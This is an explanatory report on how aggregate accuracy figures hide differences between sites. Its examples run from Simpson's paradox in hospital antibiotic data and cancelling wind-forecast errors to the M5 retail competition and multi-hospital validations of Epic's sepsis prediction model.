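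The Dutch study *Simpson's Paradox* (Reintjes, de Boer and colleagues, 2000) describes such a case among 3,519 gynaecology patients at eight hospitals. Overall, 3.3% of patients who received preventive antibiotics developed a urinary tract infection, compared with 4.6% of the others. But in the four hospitals with few infections, the rates were 1.8% with antibiotics and 0.7% without, and in the four with many, they were 13.3% and 6.5%. An analysis that kept all eight hospitals separate estimated that the risk of infection was 3.5 times as high with antibiotics.

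Taken at face value, the split by hospital shows that the antibiotics cause infections. Randomised trials had found that the drugs prevent infections, so Reintjes and colleagues judged the combined figure to be closer to the truth. They tentatively attributed the difference to two biases. Doctors gave antibiotics to the patients most at risk, which made the drugs look harmful. Hospitals that used more antibiotics also probably took other precautions, whose benefits appeared to come from the drugs. These biases roughly cancelled in the combined data, but splitting by hospital removed only the one that favoured the drugs. Adjusting for age and the risk of the procedure as well did not restore the protective effect.

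A hospital group can make the same mistake when it compares patients whose doctors consulted an AI system with patients whose doctors did not. If doctors use the system mainly for difficult cases, it will look harmful at every hospital. Breaking the results down further by site won't help, because the group still won't know how difficult each case was.

### Changes of mix within a site

A single hospital's accuracy is also an average over its patients, so it can change when the patients change, even if the system stays the same. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently in groups whose patients differ. They discuss groups such as races and sexes, but their argument also applies to hospitals. Comparing figures between groups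 therefore gives only weak evidence of whether the system has a fault, even when the figures are equal.

Some measures are less sensitive to the mix than others. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while their link to the effect stays the same. In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings on the scan, so a change in case mix is a change in prevalence. Pfohl and colleagues show that if prevalence alone differs, and patients with the disease look alike in every group, a model that ignores group membership has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in each group. So lower prevalence can't explain a drop in a diagnostic system's sensitivity at one hospital, but milder disease or a fault in the system could.

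When a model predicts future events, the patient's characteristics usually precede the outcome and help cause it. If groups differ only in those characteristics, the best possible model remains calibrated in every group, although its accuracy may vary. Poor calibration at one site is then a better warning sign than low accuracy. When the patient mix differs in measured ways, Pfohl and colleagues recommend reweighting the cases to make the groups comparable, which is standardisation applied to patients instead of sites.

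Newer methods automatically separate the effect of a changed mix of cases from a change in performance when many variables change at once. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes comparing a model's results on the kinds of cases found in both settings. Any loss on these shared cases comes from a changed relationship between the inputs and the outcome, and the rest of the loss comes from the different mix.

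Similar drops can have different causes. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) analyses a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. Its accuracy fell from 70% on general patients to 53% on patients with heart failure, mostly because the two groups had a different mix of characteristics. The accuracy of a model predicting who has health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mostly because people with the same characteristics were not equally likely to be insured in the two states. Income contributed most, perhaps because the cost of living differs.

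Sometimes the cause is a difference in how sites extract their data. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a readmission model that lost accuracy between hospitals. The analysis pointed to one input, the number of emergency department visits, in both the mix part and the performance part. The researchers then found that the hospitals had extracted the data differently. Standardising for the number of visits would have been a mistake, because the number didn't mean the same thing at each hospital.

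### Whether the best model at home is the best elsewhere

Aggregation can also reverse a comparison between models. A hospital group choosing between models will often pick the one with the highest accuracy on test data from the hospitals where developers trained it. Many studies support this habit. When researchers train a large number of models, those that do better on data from the training sites usually do better on data from elsewhere too. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the results lie close to a rising line on a graph. Many took it as a sign that models seldom rely on misleading local clues, such as marks that identify the hospital.

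Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the pattern is often a product of averaging. In a small example, model A beats model B at home, and also on 100 images from another hospital, by 80 correct answers to 75. A wins by 58 to 45 on 60 of those images but loses by 22 to 30 on the other 40. A has the higher total, although B is the better choice for those 40 images.

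To look for such images in real data, the researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task, using many network designs and training settings. They recorded each model's accuracy on images from its training sites and whether it classified each image from other sites correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches the images from other sites for a subset of a chosen size on which the models that are more accurate at the training sites do worse.

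In symbols, let zᵢⱼ be 1 if model i is right about image j and 0 if it is wrong, and let sⱼ be 1 if image j is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. Model i's accuracy on the subset is

aᵢ = (sum over j of sⱼzᵢⱼ) / (sum over j of sⱼ)

Write h for the list of home accuracies and a for the list of subset accuracies. The method minimises

correlation(h, a) + λ × (S − sum over j of sⱼ)²

The first term is low when models that do well at home do badly on the subset. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps the subset close to the target size S. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the researchers let each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and adjust them all gradually. They also transform the accuracies beforehand so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more.

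The chest X-ray models had to detect whether an image showed any abnormality. The home data came from four public collections, and the new data were 71,433 images from a single American institution. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the home data and on the new data was 0.86 across all the new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). The paper's detailed results list a weaker −0.46 for a subset of this size and −0.83 for one of 50,000, so the correlation reverses whichever figure is used.

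The researchers ran the same search on Camelyon, a dataset for training models to detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. They excluded images from hospitals 4 and 5 from training and searched each hospital's images separately. The rank correlation in the table uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| New images | Correlation, all images | Size of subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset | Random subset of same size | Hardest images, same number |
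|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (71,433) | 0.85 | 50,000 | −0.83 | −0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 (129,838) | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 (146,722) | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | +0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The evidence is strongest for the chest X-rays, where the two kinds of correlation agree. It is weaker for hospital 4 and doubtful for hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive. Salaudeen and colleagues say that outliers do not change their conclusions, but a few models with unusual accuracies may well explain the negative correlation at hospital 5.

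### Whether the search proves anything

A sceptic could reply that any search of 71,433 images for ones that good models get wrong is bound to find some. The random subsets do little to answer this, because they show only that a smaller sample does not reverse the correlation, which is to be expected. The comparison with the hardest images is more useful. The 50,000 X-rays that models most often got wrong still gave a correlation of 0.80, so the search did not merely collect blurred or mislabelled pictures.

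The best evidence that the search didn't just exploit accidental errors by particular models is that the negative correlation also appeared in models that played no part in it. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the images and another 20% to tune the method, then calculated the correlations from the remaining 20%. On the chest X-rays, the correlation was weaker but still negative when the models in the final test had entirely different network designs from those in the search. The search didn't always succeed. In a collection of sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 250 of 3,929 images.

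These controls establish that the reversal carries over to new models trained on the same home data, but not that it carries over to new patients, because the researchers tested the held-out models on the same images that the search had selected. A hospital would need a way to recognise the troublesome cases in advance. The X-ray records partly describe these cases. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest area. For the tissue images, the researchers had too little information to describe the subsets.

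In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an MIT News article, study co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This is a stronger claim than the correlations support. A negative correlation means that models with higher accuracy at the training site tend to do worse on the subset, but the top model doesn't necessarily come last.

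The subsets are also groups of images, not sites. All 71,433 X-rays came from one institution, so a table of results by hospital would have shown a single figure, not the reversal. A hospital whose patients resemble those in the subset might do better with a model that ranks lower on average, but the study did not test this. The hospital can find out by running the candidate models on its own past cases before buying one.

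## Errors that cancel across power plants and shops

When managers add up forecasts from several sites, forecasts that are too high can offset ones that are too low. Suppose a model predicts that wind farm A will produce 60 megawatts (MW) in the next hour and wind farm B 40 MW, but A produces 40 MW and B produces 60 MW. The model was wrong by 20 MW at each farm, yet it predicted the total of 100 MW exactly. A forecast of a total can therefore be more accurate than the forecast for any single site, whereas pooled accuracy can't exceed accuracy at the best site.

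Whether anyone notices these errors depends on the measure. The mean error is zero here because the positive and negative errors cancel, while the mean absolute error is 20 MW because it ignores the signs. But even the mean absolute error is zero if the analyst totals the two farms' forecasts and outputs before comparing them.

### How much error is left in the total

Suppose N power plants have the same capacity. At each one the forecast error averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ, measured as a percentage of the plant's capacity. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors at any two plants, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

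Lenzi, Steinsland and Pinson (2017), in *Benefits of spatio-temporal modelling for short term wind power forecasting*, start from the rule for two wind farms. The variance of the total is the sum of the two variances plus twice the covariance, which measures how far the two vary together. With N plants there are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

variance of the total error = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

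The fleet has N times the capacity of one plant. Dividing by N² and taking the square root therefore gives the error as a percentage of the fleet's capacity:

portfolio error = σ√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

If the error at each of 100 plants has a standard deviation of 15%, the portfolio error is 1.5% when the plants' errors are unrelated and about 3.7% when the correlation between any two plants' errors is 0.05.

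| Correlation between plants (ρ) | 10 plants | 100 plants | 1,000 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 5.7% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.2 | 7.9% | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |

If errors at different plants are unrelated, the portfolio error keeps shrinking as the fleet grows. With any positive correlation, it levels off at σ√ρ, so a company with 100 plants gains little by adding 900 more.

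Each plant's error is 15% throughout the table, even where the fleet's error is 0.5%. A failure at one plant hardly changes the fleet's error. If the error at one of the 100 plants triples to 45% and ρ stays at 0.05, the fleet's error rises from 3.66% to 3.74%.

The formula assumes that no plant's forecast is consistently too high or too low. If forecasts are always 5% too high at half the plants and 5% too low at the other half, these biases cancel out in the total but remain at every plant. Wind models do err in different directions in different places. *Towards high resolution, validated and open global wind power assessments* (2025) found that its model mostly underestimated output in the United States and west of the UK, but overestimated it in Denmark and on the UK's east coast.

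### Solar and wind fleets

Nearby plants share the same weather, so their errors tend to be correlated. *CoCopula* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this correlation at 1,149 solar sites in three American grid regions. Each site's forecast was a range of likely outputs, and the researchers combined these into a range for each region's total output that should have contained the actual total 90% of the time. When they treated the errors at different sites as independent, the regional ranges contained the actual total only 13% to 26% of the time.

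Estimating the correlations from past data raised this to between 60% and 66%. The ranges were still too narrow, partly because the site forecasts were overconfident, especially around sunrise and sunset. A further correction, based on past errors under similar conditions, brought the figure to 93% or 94%.

The published widths of these ranges allow a rough estimate of ρ. In the largest region, which has 751 sites, the range for the total was 9.6 times as wide with the estimated correlations as without them. The formula gives this ratio as √(1 + (N − 1)ρ), so ρ is about 0.12 if the sites are alike. The same calculation gives 0.20 for the 226 sites in Texas and 0.05 for the 172 sites in the third region, where even this small correlation made the range for the total three times as wide.

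Assuming instead that all sites err together makes the combined forecast range too wide. Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation*, tried this at the same 751 sites by adding up the sites' individual ranges. The resulting 90% ranges contained the actual output 97% of the time but were twice as wide as those based on estimated correlations. An operator who relied on them would pay for reserve power that was rarely needed.

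Forecast errors also cancel across wind farms. In Germany in the 2000s, typical errors were 10% to 15% of installed capacity for a single wind project and 5% to 7% for the whole country. In a large fleet, halving the error corresponds to a ρ of about 0.25. Errors cancel more when wind farms are far apart, because they seldom have the same weather. In an example from Wind Energy The Facts, a forecast for seven dispersed farms, made 24 hours ahead, had a much lower average deviation than a forecast for a single farm made only 12 hours ahead. The international research programme IEA Wind (2025) advises that combining many plants smooths their output and makes it easier to predict.

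A wind forecast with a low national error can still perform poorly at hilly sites. *Diffusion posterior sampling enables zero shot kilometre scale wind forecasting* (2026) compares a widely used forecast with measurements at stations in and around China's mountainous Shanxi province. The typical error exceeded 2 metres per second at 10.3% of stations in the flattest terrain and 25.1% of those in the most rugged. The forecast's grid was too coarse to represent individual ridges and valleys. *Geographic variability in reanalysis wind speed biases* (2025) found that wind data for the UK needed larger corrections at higher, hillier sites and at those farther from the sea. Large errors are therefore partly predictable from a site's location, but a fleet-wide figure hides that pattern.

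### Calibration that holds only on average

Errors in predicted risks can cancel too. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis. A model gives every patient at hospital A a 5% risk and every patient at hospital B a 15% risk, so it predicts 50 cases at A and 150 at B. The total of 200 is correct, so the model looks perfectly calibrated on average, but it predicts half the true number at A and one and a half times the true number at B. If doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, they will treat nobody at A and everybody at B, although sepsis is equally common at both hospitals.

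An analyst could discover this from the pooled data by grouping patients by predicted risk, since the 5% and 15% groups would both have an observed rate of 10%. But that check fails if the model gives everyone a 10% risk and the true rates are 5% at A and 15% at B. The predicted risk and the observed rate in the pooled data are then both 10%, and the analyst can find the problem only by looking at each hospital's results separately.

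Some common methods make errors cancel in this way. Standard logistic regression, which many hospitals use to predict risk, adjusts its predictions until the expected number of cases equals the actual number in the training data. If the model predicts too few cases at some of the hospitals that supplied the data, it must predict too many at others. Matching totals are therefore no evidence that the model is calibrated at each hospital.

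### From total sales to one product in one shop

The M5 competition shows how the accuracy of a retailer's forecasts changes between total sales and sales of individual products in individual stores. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes how 5,507 teams forecast daily sales at Walmart over 28 days. The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. Each team submitted 30,490 forecasts, one for every product in every store, and the organisers added these up to obtain forecasts for departments, stores, states and the total.

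The organisers divided each forecast's typical error by the typical day-to-day change in past sales. A score of 1 means the two are equal, and lower is better. Within each level, products and stores with higher sales revenue counted for more.

| Level | Number of forecasts | Winner | Runner-up | Team in 48th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.359 |
| State | 3 | 0.310 | 0.294 | 0.413 |
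| Store | 10 | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.455 |
| Department in one store | 70 | 0.573 | 0.594 | 0.600 |
| Product in one store | 30,490 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.879 |

The winner's score was more than four times as high for single products in single stores as for total sales. Errors cancelling out in the total are only part of the reason. Total sales rise and fall in a regular weekly pattern. The daily changes are large but predictable, so a good forecast gets a low score. Sales of one product in one store are often zero and follow no clear pattern.

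Comparing the teams with a benchmark at the same level avoids this problem. The benchmark was exponential smoothing, a simple method that gives recent sales more weight than older ones. The 50 best teams beat it by an average of 40% on total sales but by only 3% on individual products. A head office that saw only the 40% figure would expect a large improvement for individual products too.

The teams' ranking also changed with the level. The runner-up forecast total sales better than the winner, but came 48th among the top 50 teams on products in single stores. The team in 48th place overall had the worst forecast of total sales in the top 50, yet it beat both the winner and the runner-up on products in single stores. The runner-up had scaled its forecasts to align with separate forecasts for the highest levels, which may explain why it did better on totals than on products.

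These reversals matter less than the ranks suggest, because the top 50 teams' scores for products in single stores all lay between 0.875 and 0.912. In a companion contest on the uncertainty of the same sales, the entry described in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) came sixth of 909 overall but first on products in single stores, the level its developers consider most relevant for restocking.

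Errors at individual shops cost money even when they cancel out in the company's total. If a model predicts sales of 10 cartons of milk at one shop and 20 at another, and customers want 20 at the first and 10 at the second, the company has bought the right amount of milk overall. But the first shop turns customers away, and the second has 10 cartons left to spoil.

A model that forecasts sales of single products adequately can also fail badly on the total. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) trained a model based on decision trees on the M5 data, then used it to forecast total monthly sales directly instead of adding up its product forecasts. Such models are poor at predicting values far beyond those in their training data, and the total was 113 times the largest single series used in training. The forecast was too low by a factor of 496. A retailer therefore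 has to test a model at every level where the model will be used.

### Faults and defects

AI systems also look for faults in wind turbines and defects on production lines. A false alarm at one plant doesn't make up for a missed fault at another, but the two can cancel out in a report. Suppose wind farms A and B each have ten faults. At A, the system raises five alarms, all correct. At B, it raises 15, of which ten are correct. The head office sees 20 alarms for 20 faults. Checking each alarm against the faults would show that the system caught 75% of them across both farms, but only separate results for each farm would show that it caught 50% at A.

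Published evidence on how such systems perform at different plants is scarce. *CARE to Compare* (2024), which introduces a public dataset from several wind farms, says that many studies use data other researchers can't obtain, so nobody can reproduce the results or compare the methods properly. Even studies with data from several sites can be very small. *Supervised Transfer Learning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Wind Turbines* (2024) used data from seven turbines in five wind parks and tested its method on two faults. Only one of those faults was in a park that had supplied no training data, which isn't enough to establish how much performance varies from park to park.

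Researchers have documented the causes of AI failures in factories better than their spread. *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (2026) reports that models trained in one production setting often do far worse in another with different cameras or lighting. The challenge asked teams to find defects in settings that their models had not encountered. Images can also differ between production lines that make the same product. *Photovoltaic Defect Image Generator with Boundary Alignment Smoothing Constraint* (2025) describes images of solar cells that vary between lines in resolution, background brightness and the spacing of the cells' grid lines.

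*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a system that inspected hoods on one assembly line with about 85% accuracy. Most of its remaining errors were false alarms on white hoods, because the backlit icons on the control panel looked like surface defects against the white background. Glare from the factory lights also caused problems, so the engineers added and repositioned lights, fitted a polarising lens to the camera and retrained the model on new images. The system would probably be less than 85% accurate at a plant that made more white hoods.

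Developers can make such failures more likely by using the wrong measure to choose a model. *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection* (2026), a study of circuit-board inspection, warns that the version of a model that locates defects best may raise too many false alarms on sound boards once the boards' appearance changes. Operating conditions could have a similar effect on fault detection in wind farms. A turbine on an exposed ridge works harder than one in a sheltered valley, so a bearing temperature that is normal on the ridge may signal a fault in the valley.

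### When the total is enough

Grid operators often need only the total, because they base their decisions on the output of the whole fleet (Moradi et al., 2025). *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, explains that operators use regional wind forecasts to decide which power stations to run and how much reserve to hold. If the transmission lines have spare capacity, extra electricity from one wind farm can replace a shortfall at another, so opposite errors at the two farms offset each other on the grid as well as in the forecast.

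IEA PVPS's *Regional solar power forecasting 2020* (2020) describes methods that treat all the solar panels in a region as one virtual plant. These methods produce no forecasts for individual plants, so there are none to check. An operator who uses the regional forecast only to balance the region doesn't need plant forecasts.

The argument fails when a surplus at one place can't reach a shortage at another. In *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) studied electricity demand at more than 100 nodes in an American utility's territory. Nodes are the points where the high-voltage grid feeds local networks. They compared two models, one that forecast the utility's total demand and divided it among the nodes in fixed proportions, and one that forecast each node directly and added up the results.

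| | Typical error, utility total | Typical error, single nodes | Scaled error, single nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the total, then divide it | 18.68 | 7.88 | 2.06 |
| Forecast each node, then add up | 18.70 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

An operator who looked only at the total would see no difference between the models. The scaled error compares each forecast's error with that of a simple rule, repeating the demand from 48 hours earlier, which scores 1. By that measure, dividing up the total produced about twice the error of the simple rule, while forecasting each node directly produced less. Triebe and colleagues warn that unexpected local changes in demand can put power lines and substations at risk of damage, and spare capacity elsewhere in the territory does not protect an overloaded substation.

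Even an operator who cares only about the total has a reason to check individual sites, because their errors may stop cancelling. In the example at the start of this section, the forecast was 20 MW too high at wind farm A and 20 MW too low at B. If B closes for repairs, the forecast for the total becomes 20 MW too high. Triebe and colleagues observed such cancellation around noon on a summer Friday. The error in the utility's total shrank while the errors at the nodes grew, because the error at one large node changed direction and offset the others. They suggest treating such cancellation as a sign of hidden uncertainty.

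The cost of an error may also fall on a single site. Lenzi and colleagues note that wind farm operators pay penalties when their output differs from what they declared. A farm that produces too little pays even if another farm's surplus makes up the difference. *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering* (2025) proposes that producers make a joint offer to the market and share the resulting cost. That cost then depends on their combined error, so the producers save money when their errors cancel.

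Average costs can also hide differences between owners. *The cost of day-ahead solar forecasting errors in the United States* used local electricity prices to value forecast errors at 667 solar plants, and found that forecasts based on a public weather model had relatively low error costs on average. But the costs varied substantially between plants and years, according to PV Tech's *Solar forecasting errors in the US lower than previously thought*, so a lender to one plant needs that plant's figure.

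Performance should therefore be measured at the level where someone makes the decision and bears the consequences. In retail, that level can depend on how the forecast is used. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, explain that companies need store forecasts to restock stores and regional forecasts to restock distribution centres. A retailer should let errors cancel across a region when judging the forecast for a distribution centre, but not when judging the forecast that determines how much milk each shop receives.

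## What hospital-by-hospital results show

Each hospital chooses whether to switch on a sepsis alert and what score should trigger it, so it needs to know how well the alert works on its own patients. Independent researchers have tested the Epic Sepsis Model at enough hospitals to show how widely its performance can vary. Epic Systems is an American company that sells electronic health record software. Its model uses those records to give each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

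### The first version

Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own institution and measured an AUROC of 0.63. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases at the alert threshold. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

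Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, study co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic had identified cases from hospital bills and dated the start of sepsis to when doctors intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging cases doctors have already recognized. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead and ignored alerts that came after doctors had acted. Singh called Epic's analysis less useful to a hospital, but did not call it wrong.

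Epic responded that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have caught fewer than 33% of cases and could not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on any one threshold.

A study led by Patrick Lyons, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis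 is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

Michigan's AUROC of 0.63 was close to the average of 0.65 that *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later calculated for the first version. But the average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) cites external tests with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

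### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a large set of decision trees instead of a regression formula. Hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it before switching it on. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed one large academic hospital that takes complex cases. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, contributed one large safety-net hospital, and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, contributed a mix of academic and community hospitals. To compare the four systems on equal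 terms, the researchers found the cutoff score at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
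| Median warning time before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median length of stay | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems, so the update also cut the gap between the best and worst sites from 0.19 to 0.10. Fine-tuning may explain some of the improvement, but none of the four systems ran the new model without it, so the study cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning and the new design.

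The thresholds differ so much that no single one would suit all four systems. Epic recommends a score of 25 for a hospital's initial evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues. At that threshold, the model would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three, which would also get more false alarms than at their own thresholds. Sensitivity for the four together could still be near 60%. The scores are not probabilities, and each system had fine-tuned its own copy of the model, so there was little reason to expect a score of 25 to mean the same thing at each system.

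MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and the fewest false alarms, but its PPV was lower than OHSU's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had OHSU's prevalence and kept its own false-alarm rate, about half its alerts would be correct. With MetroHealth's prevalence, OHSU's PPV would fall from 26% to about 8%. A buyer who ranked the systems by AUROC would put MetroHealth first, Emory second, OHSU third and Michigan last. Ranking by PPV, which matters more to a nurse answering alerts, reverses the order of the first three and leaves Michigan last.

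The published figures imply a PPV of about 21% for the four systems combined. That is close to MetroHealth's PPV, but staff at Michigan would respond to nearly eight alerts for each correct one, rather than the five or so that the combined PPV implies.

Emory's column is itself a portfolio average, because it combines six hospitals. Its sensitivity of 60% could mean 80% at one hospital and 40% at another. Comparisons between patients at different hospitals may also have inflated the AUROC of 0.90, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. The 731 hospitals that use the new version belong to 95 organisations, an average of nearly eight each. Wong and colleagues advise health systems to check the model locally, but a single check on an organisation's combined records would not show how the model performs at each hospital.

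### Patients who don't appear in the figures

The new model is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so on Epic's advice the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, 20% at MetroHealth, 15% at OHSU and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed cases lowers the model's sensitivity from 60% to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. This is harsh, because doctors probably already suspected an infection in many of these patients. But at a hospital whose laboratory is slow in the first hour, the model will detect a smaller share of sepsis cases than its reported sensitivity implies.

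The figures could also overstate performance because doctors were seeing the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis includes those orders, so the alert can make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues think the effect was limited because sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new version arrived, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

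### Easy comparisons raise the score

Wong and colleagues offer two main explanations for the differences in AUROC. The model seems to detect sepsis better when patients arrive at the emergency department with it than when they develop it on a ward, and patients at Michigan and OHSU were more complex.

Another study of the second version points to a related reason. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested that version on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing staff the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of sepsis cases.

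The overall figure is higher because 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Most of the pairs used to calculate the 0.89 therefore compare a patient who had sepsis with one who soon went home. Ranking such a pair correctly is easy and does not help a doctor decide which admitted patients to worry about.

The four systems in Wong and colleagues' study probably differ in the same way. Half the encounters at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, which suggests many minor emergency visits. Encounters at Michigan and OHSU were longer. Some of the gap between 0.82 and 0.92 may therefore reflect differences in patients, and MetroHealth should not assume that its model recognises sepsis in ward patients better than Michigan's does.

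### Counting patients or counting predictions

A patient at Michigan typically received 93 scores. An analyst can evaluate the model once per patient or once per prediction, and this choice can change the result more than testing the model at another hospital does.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis on the third day. The model raises ten alerts on the first day, when nothing is wrong, and one more six hours before the sepsis begins. This is a success if results are counted by patient, but it is one correct alert and ten false ones if they are counted by prediction and an alert is correct only when sepsis follows within eight hours.

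Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to the same 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, which ran the second version silently and without fine-tuning.

| | Counted by patient | Counted by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

For patients with sepsis, the per-patient count used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays typically lasted less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm.

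For the count by prediction, the researchers took the highest score from the previous two hours at each hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They also tried muting the model for eight hours after each alert. Muting is a common way to spare staff from repeated alerts, but it lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alarms, and each one could mute a later, correct alert.

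Other studies found much smaller drops. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC fell from 0.89 by patient to 0.84 by prediction. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the range across the four systems fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.85 when the model had to predict sepsis within 12 hours. Both studies used fine-tuned models, which may have helped, but the method probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so they compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time. Pooling the predictions from all hours raises the AUROC if the model gives higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins. The 0.62 is therefore more pessimistic, but it is closer to what a doctor needs when choosing between two patients who arrived together.

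The choice of unit can also change which hospital looks best. OHSU had the highest PPV of the four systems when measured by patient, but Emory had the highest when measured by prediction with a four-hour limit. On the second measure, staff would have to evaluate 24 alerts to find one case at Emory, compared with 60 at OHSU and 69 at Michigan.

The better method depends on how a hospital uses the score. Counting by patient suits a hospital that uses it to put people on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, while counting by prediction suits one that messages a nurse's phone each time the score is high. Two hospitals can't compare their results until they know they counted the same way.

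### Differences between wards of one hospital

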